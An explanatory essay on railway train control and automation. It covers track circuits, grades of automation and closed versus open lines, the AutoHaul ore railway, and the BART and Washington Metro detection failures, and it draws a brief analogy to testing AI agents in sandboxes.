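# Why automation proven in closed settings fails in open, mixed ones, from railways to AI agents

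## How trains are automated and how far driverless running has spread

Automatic train operation means that a machine, rather than a driver, starts, drives and stops a train. Passengers first rode on such trains in the 1950s, and some metros have run without drivers since 1981. Nearly all of those driverless trains run on closed lines, where the operator controls access and traffic and there are few or no outside people, road vehicles or other operators' trains on the track. Trains on open lines have to deal with level crossings, trespassers, weather, animals and other companies' trains. Most mainlines, the regional and long-distance routes that make up a national network, are open. Automation has gone much less far on them, and someone still sits at the front of the train to watch the track ahead.

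### Keeping trains apart

Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so a fast train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see ahead. Railways therefore usually keep trains apart by dividing the track into sections, called fixed blocks, and letting only one train into each at a time. *Automatic Train Control*, a 1976 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes metro blocks as short as 40 feet and others more than half a mile long.

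Applying the rule requires detecting whether a block is occupied, and for well over a century the standard device for this has been the track circuit. Insulated joints split the rails into electrically separate lengths. A battery feeds current into the rails at one end of the block, and at the other end that current holds up the moving arm of a relay, an electromagnetic switch. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and short the circuit. The relay loses its current, the arm drops under its own weight, and the signal at the entrance to the block turns red. A broken rail, a dead battery or a burned-out coil also drops the arm, so these faults stop traffic just as a train would. Engineers call this fail-safe design. But the circuit responds only to things that change the current, so the signal stays green if a person or a fallen tree is on the track.

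Drivers need warning before they reach a red signal, so the signals work in sequence. In a simple three-colour arrangement, green means the next blocks are clear, yellow means the driver should be ready to stop at the next signal, and red means stop. Because a driver can still miss a signal, many metros added the trip stop, a mechanical arm beside the track. The arm rises when the signal is red and catches a trigger on any train that passes, which applies the emergency brake. The trip stop is an early form of automatic train protection (ATP), which brakes a train if it exceeds its permitted speed or distance.

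Cab signals took the idea further. The rails carry a pulsed current, and equipment on the train reads the pulse rate as a speed command. In the chapter's example, 180 pulses a minute means proceed, 75 means medium speed, and no pulses means stop, so a dead circuit is again safe. A driver who goes too fast hears a warning and typically has two or three seconds to brake. If the driver doesn't, the equipment applies the brakes, and the driver cannot release them until the train has stopped.

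Junctions need a further safeguard, called an interlocking. It links the signals to the points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other), so when a signaller sets one route, the interlocking blocks every conflicting one. The points stay locked until the train has gone through.

More recent systems give the train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated place and no farther. From this the onboard computer works out a braking curve: for every distance from the limit, the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If the brakes slow the train at a constant rate *b*, the permitted speed at distance *d* is

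v = √(2bd)

With *b* at 0.7 metres per second squared, the permitted speed is about 135 km/h at 1,000 metres from the limit and about 67 km/h at 250 metres, so a quarter of the distance allows half the speed. Real curves lie below this ideal because they also allow for gradients, the time the brakes need to take effect, and errors in the train's measured speed and position.

### Who or what does which part of the work

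*Automatic Train Control* divides these jobs into protection, operation and supervision, categories railway engineers still use. Protection prevents collisions and derailments, and it overrides the other two. Operation covers what a passenger would think of as driving: leaving the station, holding a speed, stopping at the platform and working the doors. The control room handles supervision, which means setting the timetable, assigning routes, and holding or speeding up trains when service becomes irregular.

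Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within the limits that train protection enforces. Its core is a control loop that compares the train's actual speed with the commanded speed and adjusts the motors and brakes to reduce the difference. For station stops, a track marker before the platform triggers programmed braking, and markers closer in correct for wheel slip or slide.

Separating protection from driving lets engineers apply their most demanding proofs to the protection system, which has a small, well-defined job, and hold the driving software to a lower standard. If the driving software makes a mistake, the train overshoots a platform or runs late, but the protection system still keeps it away from the train in front.

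One protection function on the 1976 list, "train and track surveillance", does not fit this pattern well. It means watching the train itself and the track ahead. Track circuits detect some broken rails, but otherwise they do little to monitor the line, and neither do trip stops, cab signals or interlocking, because this equipment exists to manage trains and routes. Drivers kept watch, and on most railways they still do. According to the chapter, every metro control system then in service or under development used automation only for normal running and left breakdowns and emergencies to staff.

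### CBTC and ETCS

Many metros use communications-based train control (CBTC), a radio-based signalling system. Each train calculates its own position and transmits it continuously, and trackside computers send back a movement authority that ends a safe margin behind the train in front. Because the protected zone moves with the train, trains can follow one another more closely than fixed blocks allow. CBTC products, such as SelTrac, Siemens's Trainguard MT and Alstom's Urbalis, are generally proprietary. This is workable for a metro because it usually owns both the track and every train on it.

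At the end of the 1980s, the mainline railways of what is now the European Union used 14 national train control systems, and a locomotive that crossed a border needed equipment for both sides. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the common train protection standard meant to replace them, and it forms the signalling part of a wider programme, the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). In its simpler version, Level 1, a train picks up its movement authority from balises, which are transponders fixed to the track. *ERTMS Levels* (2010), a factsheet from UNIFE, the European rail supply industry's association, explains that the onboard equipment then calculates the maximum speed and the next braking point. At Level 2, a trackside server called the radio block centre sends the authority by radio, so a train can get a new one before it reaches the next balise.

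ETCS protects a train but does not drive it. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* that it was not designed to detect obstacles either. Several of them work for AŽD Praha, a Czech signalling company that is testing driverless technology on a regional line. Their test train has a software layer between ETCS and the automation, which lets the train react to obstacles without any change to ETCS. They also doubt that ETCS's method of locating a train, by counting wheel turns between balises, will be good enough without a driver.

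### The grades of automation

The industry describes how much a machine does by grade of automation (GoA), a scale that runs from 0 to 4.

| Grade | What the equipment does | What staff on the train still do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Nothing; the driver runs on sight | Everything |
| GoA1 | Brakes if the driver exceeds the limits | The driver drives, works the doors, watches the track and deals with emergencies |
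| GoA2 | Drives from station to station | A driver in the cab sees to the doors, watches the track and takes over when something fails |
| GoA3 | Drives, with no driver in the cab | An attendant works the doors, helps passengers and handles emergencies |
| GoA4 | Drives, works the doors and responds to emergencies | Nothing; the train needs no staff aboard |

The step from GoA2 to GoA3 is by far the biggest. At GoA2 the driver no longer works the controls but still watches the track. At GoA3 the attendant may be anywhere on the train, so sensors or a well-kept fence must make up for the lack of a driver watching the track. On a mainline, according to Gurnik and colleagues, the automated system must then monitor the space in front of the train, handle degraded modes (running with part of the normal system failed or switched off), make decisions, and look after doors and other onboard functions.

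The grades describe the staff a train needs, which may differ from the staff on board. Hong Kong's South Island line runs at GoA4 but still has an attendant on every train. News reports also call trains "driverless" when there is a driver in the cab, which causes a lot of confusion about how automated mainlines are.

### From the 1920s to the mainline

Engineers in Berlin tested a driverless train near Krumme Lanke station in 1928. Regular use began in 1952, when an automatic shuttle in the Paris Métro started carrying passengers along 770 metres of track, following a guide-line between the rails. It ran until 1956. Barcelona used light-sensitive cells to drive trains automatically in the early 1960s, and London began a pilot on the Woodford to Hainault section of the Central line in 1964. The Victoria line, which opened in 1968, was the first full-scale railway built from the start for automatic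 driving. It was a GoA2 line, with a member of staff in the cab of each train.

Small driverless shuttles appeared at American airports in the 1970s. The first driverless urban line opened in Kobe, Japan, in February 1981, serving an artificial island and linking it to the city. Lille opened a driverless line in 1983 and Vancouver in 1985. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, has no drivers but keeps an attendant on board. Most of these lines were new, so their builders could design them to run without drivers. Paris later also converted an existing line to GoA4, Line 1, which had run automatically with drivers on board since 1972.

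Mainlines took up automatic driving more slowly and kept the driver. On German high-speed lines with continuous signalling, drivers can let the onboard computer run the train at the highest speed allowed while they watch the track for obstacles. In 2018 the central London section of Thameslink, a commuter route, became the first part of Britain's national network to use ATO. The European Union added a common specification for mainline GoA2 to its rules in 2023, so that one company's trains can in principle drive themselves on another's track with a driver supervising. Mainlines have largely stopped at GoA2, perhaps as much because of cost, labour and law as because of technology.

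### What has carried over by late 2026

Driverless metros are now common. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the international association of public transport (UITP), counts 60 urban areas with at least one GoA4 line at the end of 2023, up from 13 in 2000. These lines totalled 2,279 km, 75% more than three years earlier. The count does not include Riyadh's six driverless lines, which total 176 km and opened around the turn of 2025.

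Metros run on their own separate track, but that evidently does not make them driverless. GoA4 lines made up 11% of the world's metro length, so close to nine-tenths of it still had staff on the trains. The clearest example is the United States, where almost every transit system still requires an operator aboard, as McMurray (2026) reported in October in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*. Honolulu has a fully automated line, and Washington and Los Angeles have plans that would take years to carry out.

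Away from the cities, one long-distance railway runs without drivers, the mining company Rio Tinto's ore line in Western Australia. It carries no passengers.

It is harder to settle whether any open mainline carries passengers without a driver, because several have been announced as doing so. Perhaps the best-known claim concerns a Czech railcar, which DW's *Europe's first driverless train launched in Czech Republic* (2025) described as the first in Europe to carry passengers on an open line. But Czech law required a driver on board, according to Ground News' *The first autonomous train that will carry passengers has departed from Kopidlno*, which summarises a report by the Czech outlet Novinky.cz. AŽD, which built the railcar, says it ran more than 3,000 km with passengers between April and early October 2025. Railvolution's *AŽD's autonomous train runs with passengers* (2025) lists the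 handful of weekend and holiday dates on which it ran. AŽD hopes to run a different line autonomously every day by 2030.

In Moscow, one train on the Central Circle, an urban ring line, has carried passengers in an automated test mode since 2024. It too has a driver in the cab. Fully driverless service there will come after 2029, according to Stolchnev and Yashchenko's *Russian Railways to introduce 60 driverless EMUs on Moscow Central Circle* (2026). Copenhagen has committed the most money. In February 2026 its suburban railway, the S-Bane, ordered 226 GoA4 trains for about three billion euros. *Siemens and Stadler consortium to deliver fully automated trains for S-Bane Copenhagen* (DSB, Siemens Mobility and Stadler, 2026) calls the S-Bane the world's largest "open railway system" with this grade of automation. However, the S-Bane runs mostly on its own tracks, so it is closer to a metro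 than that phrase suggests, and the first trains will not be ready for service until 2032.

The closest thing to an exception is Japan's Kashii Line, an ordinary suburban railway near Fukuoka. It is 25 km long, with 16 stations and, according to Fukuoka Now's *Automation Test at JR Kyushu Kashii Line*, 46 level crossings. Since March 2024 its operator, JR Kyushu, has run automatic trains there in normal commercial service, with an attendant in the front cab who has no driver's licence. Japan created its own grade for this arrangement, GoA2.5. In *人に優しい鉄道の自動運転*, a prize citation, the Japanese transport ministry (MLIT) praises JR Kyushu for building on its existing protection system without large new investment along the track. The company plans to extend the practice to parts of two busier routes, the Kagoshima and Nippo main lines, by late 2027, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand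 Driverless Train Operations*.

Whether the Kashii Line counts as driverless depends on the definition of a driver. It has run without a licensed driver for more than two years, which is a real advance. But an attendant still checks that the way is safe and makes emergency stops, the part of the work that a closed line makes unnecessary. As of late 2026, no operator appears to carry passengers on an open mainline in regular service with nobody at the front of the train.

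An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments whose contents and outside connections the tester sets, and then deploy them among people, other agents and unexpected input. Railways have been attempting the same move from closed to open conditions for decades and have recorded the difficulties in unusual detail.

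## What a closed line takes out of the machine's task

A driver on an open line watches for people and obstructions, checks that passengers are clear of the doors, brakes earlier on wet rails, notices odd noises, and talks to the signaller when something goes wrong. The builders of driverless metros designed lines that made much of this work unnecessary, and then automated most of the rest.

### Which duties disappear

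The International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for driverless metros, IEC 62267 (published in Slovenia as SIST's *Railway applications*, 2010), covers only the measures that make up for a missing driver or attendant. It lists possible safeguards for each of the driver's duties, and many are walls, doors and rules rather than sensors. The table sets out the main features of a closed line in a similar way.

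| Feature | What it removes | Duty it makes largely unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels and viaducts | Road vehicles, animals and, in tunnels, weather | Watching for obstructions; allowing for rain, ice and leaves |
| Fences and locked gates at platform ends | Most trespassers | Watching for people on the track and sounding the horn |
| Platform screen doors | Falls from the platform | Watching the platform edge while entering a station |
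| A single fleet | Differences in braking, length and door position | Adapting to the train |
| One operator | Other companies' trains and work on the track that nobody announced | Dealing with unfamiliar traffic and other companies' controllers |
| One rulebook | Changes of procedure along the route | Knowing which rules apply where |

These features depend on one another. Platform doors are only practical if every train has its doors in the same places. That usually means a single fleet, which is much easier to keep if one operator decides what runs.

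Closing a line also creates some hazards. A passenger can get trapped between a platform door and the train, and a fire is more dangerous in a tunnel than in a field. The standard therefore has safeguards for the gap behind the platform doors, smoke, flooding and emergency exits. Engineers accept these hazards because there are few of them and they stay in known places, so a fixed device can deal with each one.

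Other duties pass to staff in a control room or on a roving team. These include rescuing passengers, removing a stranded train and checking that the track is clear, and the standard calls for rules on all three.

### Approving the train and its surroundings together

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a driverless metro, that argument depends on the tunnel and the platform doors as much as on the software. The standard for these metros covers trains on an "exclusive guideway" and excludes intercity and mainline services unless a transport authority specifically asks for it to apply. It also has a clause on level crossings, so the separation from other traffic is not always complete.

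Even within those limits, following the standard does not make a line safe enough to approve. Its introduction says the requirements for a particular line can only come from a risk analysis of the conditions there. The hazard analysis behind the standard, IEC's *Railway applications* (2011), draws on driverless systems in North America, Europe and Asia. It lists hazards with their causes and possible safeguards, but leaves the choice of safeguards to the transport authority and the safety regulator. It also warns against applying the list to a line without considering the surroundings and the "local safety culture".

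If an operator removed the platform doors, or moved the trains to a line without them, the old safety case would no longer hold, even though the trains and their software had not changed.

### How often the hard case comes up

A simple model shows how much the surroundings matter. List the hazards: a person on the track, a car on a crossing, a door closing on a passenger. For each one, multiply how often it occurs per kilometre (*r*), the chance that the train mishandles it (*m*) and the harm that follows if it does (*h*). Over a distance *D*,

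expected harm = D × (r₁m₁h₁ + r₂m₂h₂ + r₃m₃h₃ + …)

Better sensors and software reduce *m*. Lower speeds reduce *h*, and often *m* too, because a slow train stops sooner. Fences and tunnels reduce *r* without making the machine any more capable.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a train meets a person on the track once per 10 million km on a closed line and once per 10,000 km on an open one, and that it mishandles half of these encounters. Over 3 million km, it would meet an average of 0.3 people on the closed line and 300 on the open one. The expected number of failures would therefore be 0.15 on the closed line and 150 on the open one.

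If the encounters are independent, the chance of finishing with no failures is e^(−F), where *F* is the expected number of failures. The table compares three levels of skill over the same 3 million km.

| Cases mishandled | Closed line: expected failures | Closed line: chance of a clean record | Open line: expected failures | Open line: chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 | 74% | 300 | practically zero |
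| Half | 0.15 | 86% | 150 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | over 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

A train that never reacts to anyone would still have about a three-in-four chance of a clean record on the closed line, because it would probably never meet anyone. A clean record there is therefore very weak evidence of skill, and calculating confidence bounds doesn't change that. To keep expected failures on the open line to 0.15, a train could mishandle no more than one case in 2,000.

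The model treats *m* as a fixed property of the machine, which makes the closed-line record look like better evidence about open lines than it is. A person on a metro track is quite likely to be a maintenance worker in bright clothing whom the control room knows about, while a person on an open line may be a child at dusk. A train that copes with half of the first kind of hazard may cope with far fewer of the second, so an operator cannot simply measure *m* in one place and use it in another. The sum also leaves out hazards that nobody thought to list, and an open line has more of these.

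### AutoHaul, a long railway with one owner

Rio Tinto's ore railway in Western Australia is a good test of these ideas because it is only partly closed. Public roads cross the line, which runs for hundreds of kilometres through remote country. But one company owns the track, trains, mines and port terminals, and nearly all the traffic is iron ore. The locomotives were "a pure GE fleet" when GE signed a contract to service them (GE, 2016). *Recommendations and Roadmaps Towards Intelligent Railways* (De Donato, Tang, Bešinović and colleagues, 2026) treats fully autonomous trains on open railways as a subject for research.

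The automation system is called AutoHaul. The fullest account of it is Jackson's 2019 article for *Railway Gazette International*, based on an interview with Rio Tinto's Shaun Robertson. The network then had 1,700 km of track and 57 trainsets, and connected 16 mines to four ports. The trains run under ETCS Level 2. A program called the Driving Strategy Engine, developed from a system for advising drivers, determines how to handle the train on each stretch.

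#### Crossings and cameras

Rio Tinto put the main lookout equipment at the crossings rather than on the trains. Laser scanners check whether anything is standing on the crossing. If so, the system shortens the approaching train's movement authority so that it stops before the crossing, and issues a new one when the way is clear. Cameras switch on as a train approaches so that controllers in Perth, about 1,500 km away, can check the crossing themselves. Streetlights also come on whenever the crossing operates or something obstructs it, according to Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues in *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, an account by the supplier, Hitachi Rail.

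This greatly narrows the job of watching the track. A driver has to recognise any possible danger anywhere along the route, while the scanners only have to detect whether something is inside a marked area at a few dozen known places. Even so, *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* (Hughes, 2022), a presentation by a Rio Tinto engineer, lists difficulties with wildlife, vegetation, dust, the sun, maintenance workers, trains on the next track and the crossing's own reflective barriers.

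Rio Tinto had to replace the driver's other senses. Trackside detectors check for overheated bearings and dragging equipment. The train stops automatically if something is dragging, while a hot bearing limits it to 40 km/h until it reaches a set stopping point. Each locomotive also has an impact detector and a video recorder because, as Hughes explains, a train could hit a car in a remote place and stay on the rails without anybody knowing.

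People on the track away from the crossings are harder to deal with. Track workers have electronic protection, which Rio Tinto linked to AutoHaul, but some worksites rely on a lookout to warn of approaching trains. According to the Australian rail safety regulator, ONRSR, Rio Tinto has been developing track transponders that make a driverless train sound its horn and flash its lights before it reaches such a site. The company has also studied forward-facing cameras that could tell people from animals.

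Drivers still handle trains at the ports and coastal yards. As Jackson describes it, a driver prepares the train for the main line, contacts the control centre, climbs down and turns on automatic operation with a switch on the outside of the locomotive. Other former drivers work in response teams around the network and go out to stopped trains. Rio Tinto was able to decide from the start where driverless running would end because it ran everything on both sides of that boundary.

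#### Cost, delay and approval

Even with all this control, automation took far longer than the company expected. Fox Business' *Rio Tinto Steams Ahead With First Driverless Ore Train* (2017) reports that in early 2012 Rio Tinto announced a budget of US$518 million and a rollout after two years. By June 2016 the project was two years late. In an interview for Engineering News' *World's biggest robots delay dims zeal to automate mine trains* (2016), Andrew Harding, the head of the iron ore business, blamed the delay on underestimating the mechanical work and having to introduce software upgrades carefully. The delays led Rio Tinto to cut its ore production forecast.

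According to Jackson, Rio Tinto had to put 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons through its workshops to fit electronically controlled brakes while the railway was running at full capacity. It also laid the new signalling over the old, with a switch in the cab to choose between them.

The project finished in December 2018 and cost $940 million, according to Briginshaw's *Rio Tinto completes Pilbara automation* (2018). That is about 80% over the 2012 budget, if both figures are in US dollars.

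Trains began running automatically with a driver aboard in early 2017. By the end of March 2018 they had covered more than 3 million km, as Railway Gazette (2018) reported, and about 65% of all train kilometres were automatic. The example above uses the same distance, but the two are not quite comparable because these trains had a driver who could step in. A 100 km trial with nobody aboard took place in October 2017 under the regulator's supervision.

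The regulator accredited AutoHaul in May 2018. In National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, Lido Costa, the project's principal engineer, called winning the regulator's approval one of the biggest challenges. There were "so many hazards to mitigate", and independent assessors in France, Italy, England and Australia had to sign off on the system's safety. Much of the preparation concerned the people and places around the trains. Rio Tinto wrote more than 1,000 documents to qualify staff to operate and maintain the new systems, and introduced new procedures for 61 private crossings used for farm access and maintenance.

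#### What the trains have done since

The first loaded train without a driver ran on 10 July 2018, covering more than 280 km from the Tom Price mine to the port of Cape Lambert. By February 2019, 51 of the 57 trainsets were running unattended. Rio Tinto left out the other six because their rolling stock was near the end of its life. Driverless trains had travelled more than 1 million km by the end of 2018, according to Briginshaw, and more than 30 million km by August 2022, according to Hughes. A 166 km branch to a new mine extended the network to more than 1,866 km, according to Global Railway Review's *First fully digitally automated AutoHaul network connects Australian mine to port*.

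The machine drives more consistently than people did. Robertson told Jackson that times on one section of about 25 minutes typically varied by five minutes either way between drivers, but by only 30 seconds under automatic operation. Rio Tinto also no longer has to stop trains on the way to change drivers. Robertson said the biggest safety gain came from this, because drivers made fewer long car journeys to remote changeover points. That gain is unrelated to how well the train responds to a hazard on the track.

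There is much less evidence on that question. By 2022 the network had 57 crossings with active warnings, 47 of them in AutoHaul territory. After 30 million km, Hughes wrote that the obstruction detectors had had "no true success", because Rio Tinto had been fortunate enough not to need them. He was still confident that they would work, and two incidents give that view some support. In one, a truck stayed on a crossing too long and the train stopped about 55 metres away. In the other, someone drove around the barriers and the system applied the emergency brake. Two or three such incidents are encouraging, but they cannot establish how often the system would fail, and the distance record mostly reflects a low *r*.

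In another case, *m* is close to 1 whoever is driving. A loaded train weighs up to about 37,000 tonnes and needs at least 700 metres to stop, so if a car enters the crossing just as the train does, nothing on the train can prevent the collision. Hughes says the detectors can't prevent such collisions, and he describes drivers' attempts to intervene at crossings as "rarely successful". Removing the driver therefore adds little risk in these cases. The way to reduce the harm is to keep cars off the crossing with better barriers or a bridge.

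### Whether control matters more than fences

AutoHaul shows that a railway can run without drivers even if the public can get onto parts of it. Rio Tinto could change everything else about the railway. It could fit every locomotive and wagon with the same equipment, put scanners at public crossings, rewrite the rules for its staff and keep drivers in the yards. It could also let trains stop whenever something seemed wrong. Yusuf and colleagues note that the trains have no fixed timetable and leave when they are loaded, and nobody is on board to be stranded. On a busy mainline, an unnecessary stop can delay several companies' trains and leave hundreds of passengers stuck between stations, so a system there can't be nearly as cautious.

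But Rio Tinto's trains also run through desert, and a single case cannot fully separate the effects of control from those of having so few people around. Japan's Kashii Line, a rough comparison, also has one operator, but it has 46 level crossings in 25 km, against 47 in AutoHaul territory on a network of well over 1,000 km. Most of the Japanese crossings presumably carry more traffic, too. Control was enough to replace the licensed driver there, but the trains apparently still need an attendant to watch the track.

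Fencing off a line isn't enough to let trains run without staff, since most metros have separate track and still carry staff. Controlling the railway also doesn't guarantee that automation is worth the money. Rio Tinto's neighbours BHP and Fortescue run their own ore railways, and in 2016 both told Engineering News that they had no plans for driverless trains.

Control probably matters more than fences for hazards that arise inside a railway, such as incompatible equipment, unannounced work and conflicting rules. The danger from outside people and vehicles depends on how often they get onto the track, and a desert can limit that about as well as a fence can. Neither control nor a fence removes the danger of one train hitting another, as an AutoHaul collision in 2024 showed. Preventing that depends on signalling that tracks the position of every train.

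## Train detection failures in San Francisco and Washington

Track circuits normally detect trains, but they can fail even on a closed line, as they did on two American metros. San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) opened in 1972 and the Washington Metro in 1976. Each had its own new track and a single operator, and their designers planned for automatic driving from the start. Yet both had track circuits that sometimes showed an occupied section as empty. BART discovered this early, and the main effect was lost capacity. In Washington, the fault led to a collision in 2009 that killed nine people.

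### BART's overrun at Fremont

BART's planners wanted trains to run at up to 80 mph and as little as 90 seconds apart, with one operator aboard to watch the track and make announcements. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), about a third of the 71-mile network was underground, a third elevated, and a third at ground level, fenced off and without level crossings.

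The track circuits both detected trains and sent them speed commands. According to *Reliability Improvement of BART Train Control* (Turner, 1978), trackside equipment sent a six-bit code for one of eight speeds. To guard against interference, the train accepted a code only if two in a row matched. It then turned the code into a reference frequency and compared that with a frequency from the wheels to decide whether to speed up or brake.

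Matching the codes could not catch a fault in the later steps. On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART opened, a crystal oscillator on one train ran at the wrong frequency and produced too high a speed command. The train overran Fremont station, at the end of the line, and hit a sandpile meant to stop runaway trains (Friedlander, 1975, *Fixing BART*). The accident caused only minor injuries. The supplier, Westinghouse, later modified the equipment so that two parallel circuits calculated the speed and the train braked if their results differed.

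A 1971 hazard analysis had raised the possibility of a train generating too high a speed command, but the consultants running the project did not follow it up, according to *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART* (Hickman, 1994). They had awarded the control contract to the lowest bidder, whose system had no prototype. By 1972 the opening was three years late and politicians were pressing for service to begin. Fewer than half of the cars had adequate checks in the yard before the opening, and none had a complete test of its control system.

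### The trains BART could not detect

The inquiries that followed the overrun exposed a more basic problem with train detection, which had not caused the overrun. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that BART's trains did not always connect the two rails well enough to short the track circuit. A film of rust or dirt on the rails can cause this. A moving train soon rolls onto cleaner rail, but one that stops on a bad patch may stay undetected while another train approaches from behind.

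A study of BART by the research institute Battelle identified unsafe conditions that could arise if several detection circuits failed at once, according to Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, recommended replacing the fail-safe concept with a more organised approach to safety engineering in *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973). In a fatal collision in January 1975, a BART train without passengers hit a maintenance vehicle that the system could not detect.

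BART first responded by keeping trains at least one station apart, about two miles on average. By 1978 its central computer enforced this rule. A longer-term fix, Sequential Occupancy and Release, used minicomputers at the stations to check the order in which trains entered and left sections of track. It cleared a train to move only if the sequence made sense, so a train that was no longer detected in one section but had not been detected in the next still counted as present. Engineers began designing the system in 1973, but it had not entered service when Turner wrote in 1978.

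In 1976 trains ran through San Francisco every six minutes instead of every two, which was a third of the planned capacity. The one-station rule alone made the planned service impossible, because trains took about three minutes to get from one station to the next. Stations were 2.1 miles apart on average, and trains averaged 42 mph including stops.

Breakdowns probably account for much of the rest. As much as half of the fleet was often out of service for repairs, and only about two-thirds of the trains sent out in the morning got through the day without a fault. The separation rule made each breakdown worse because it prevented BART from running trains in both directions on one track to get around a failed train. The whole line slowed until staff removed the train.

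### How Washington's Metro lost a train

A Washington track circuit works much like the battery and relay described earlier, but it uses a coded audio-frequency signal. A transmitter in an equipment room sends the signal to one end of the track section, and a receiver in the same room picks it up from the other end. The receiver keeps the relay energized only if the signal is strong enough and carries the right code (NTSB, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains*, 2010).

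The collision happened on a 738-foot section of the Red Line near Fort Totten station. The transmitter's amplifier there also produced stray pulses, called parasitic oscillation, which passed through the metal equipment rack into the receiver without reaching the rails. Because the amplifier produced them only while transmitting, the pulses matched the code's timing, and the receiver accepted them as the real signal. The relay would therefore stay up even when a train fully shorted the rails.

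The pulses became strong enough to do this five days before the collision. On 17 June 2009, under a programme to renew ageing equipment, a crew replaced one of the circuit's connections to the rails with another manufacturer's part. To get the relay to lift, they had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was well within its design limits. In later tests, the fault disappeared at both 30% and 60%.

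For the next five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. Another feature of the design kept the trains behind from hitting them. The system sent speed commands only to sections registered as occupied, so an undetected train received none, and its equipment responded as if ordered to stop. Trains moving at normal speed coasted into the next section, where the system detected them again, and carried on. Drivers were used to losing speed commands briefly, and none reported a problem.

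On 22 June train 214 was following another train closely in the evening rush. Its driver was operating it by hand, against the rules, and entered the section at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45. The six-car train was about 450 feet long, short enough to fit inside the section, and its low speed allowed it to stop there. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same braking rate a train entering at 45 mph would have needed more than three times the distance, at least 1,450 feet, and its front would have reached the next section.

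The train behind, 112, was running automatically. The system sent it a stop command, but 39 seconds later cleared it to run at 55 mph because the section ahead now appeared empty. The system kept sending the 55 mph command until the trains collided, less than a minute later. The driver of train 112 pressed the emergency brake, but the NTSB concluded that she did not have enough time to stop once train 214 came fully into view. She and eight other people on her train died.

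Washington's protection system calculated speed commands only from the sections it detected as occupied at that moment. It had no record that a train had entered the section and never left. BART's added logic was meant for this situation, and similar logic would probably have kept train 112 where it was.

Control-room software raised alarms about the faulty circuit. But it produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network, classed them as minor and cleared them automatically after a minute. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to foresee the collision.

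### Why the tests missed the faults

In routine checks of the Fort Totten circuit, crews had imitated a train by laying a conductor called a shunt across the rails 10 feet from the transmitter end, then checked whether the relay dropped. After the collision, investigators found that the circuit detected a shunt reliably only at that end, where crews had tested it. It missed a shunt in the middle and detected one at the other end only some of the time.

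The leader of the crew that installed the new part said she had tested all three places and the circuit had passed. Her crew also watched two trains go through and noticed no problem, although recorded data showed that the circuit had failed to detect the first. The circuit was also flickering between occupied and empty when no train was there. The crew reported this before going off duty, but nobody acted on the resulting work order.

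The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the Metro, had a similar failure in 2005. A circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains, and the drivers behind them braked and stopped, by their own estimates, about 50 and 20 feet short. Engineers then added a shunt test in the middle of the section and wrote software to search past records for undetected trains. But none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed in 2009 knew about the new test, and WMATA could find no records of the monthly searches the engineers had recommended.

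The engineers did not find the cause in 2005 either. One of them examined the old parts with an instrument that could not measure frequencies high enough to show the stray pulses. Investigators tested the same parts in 2009 and found the pulses. Records showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

Such faults were also rare. In late 2009 technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found eight with stray pulses strong enough to need correction. A test of 50 random circuits would have had about a three-in-four chance of missing all eight. Before the renewal programme, WMATA had tried old and new parts together at three places in its yards and found no incompatibility.

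BART's workshops had a similar difficulty with intermittent faults. When Turner's task group began work in 1975, technicians were finding nothing wrong after half of the onboard control system's failures in service. Cars that seemed to work in the yard went back into service and soon failed again.

In each of these cases, a component failed in a way that the tests did not reproduce. Fail-safe design gave little protection because it mainly deals with signals that disappear. At Fremont the train had a speed command, but it was the wrong one. On the faulty track circuits, a signal remained when it should have disappeared. The NTSB pointed out that fail-safe design depends on the designer foreseeing every catastrophic failure. A 1980 analysis of how Washington's trains might collide did not cover failures inside the track circuits.

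The faults could still have been found. The 1971 analysis had identified the danger of excessive speed commands on BART, and the NTSB concluded that the 2005 test would have exposed the fault in the Fort Totten circuit if crews had used it properly. Data from ordinary service also showed the circuit failing to detect train after train for five days. Automatic checks of that data might have been more useful than another test with a shunt, and the NTSB urged WMATA to introduce them.

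### Automatic driving returns to Washington

After the collision, WMATA switched all its trains to manual driving. This did not repair the track circuits, which also set the speed limits for manually driven trains. WMATA's chief executive, Randy Clarke, said in Fortune's *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026) that the fault had nothing to do with automatic driving, and the NTSB's findings support him. Manual driving may still keep drivers more alert, but the two drivers who stopped in time in 2005 had been running their trains automatically.

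Manual driving lasted about 15 years. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024, with a driver still aboard, according to the Washington Examiner's *Metro board votes to automate Red Line fully with driverless trains*. It returned to the other lines in 2025. The local safety commission raised concerns about automated trains overrunning in about spring 2025, as FOX 5 DC reported in *WMATA to vote on budget plan that includes Red Line automation* (2026).

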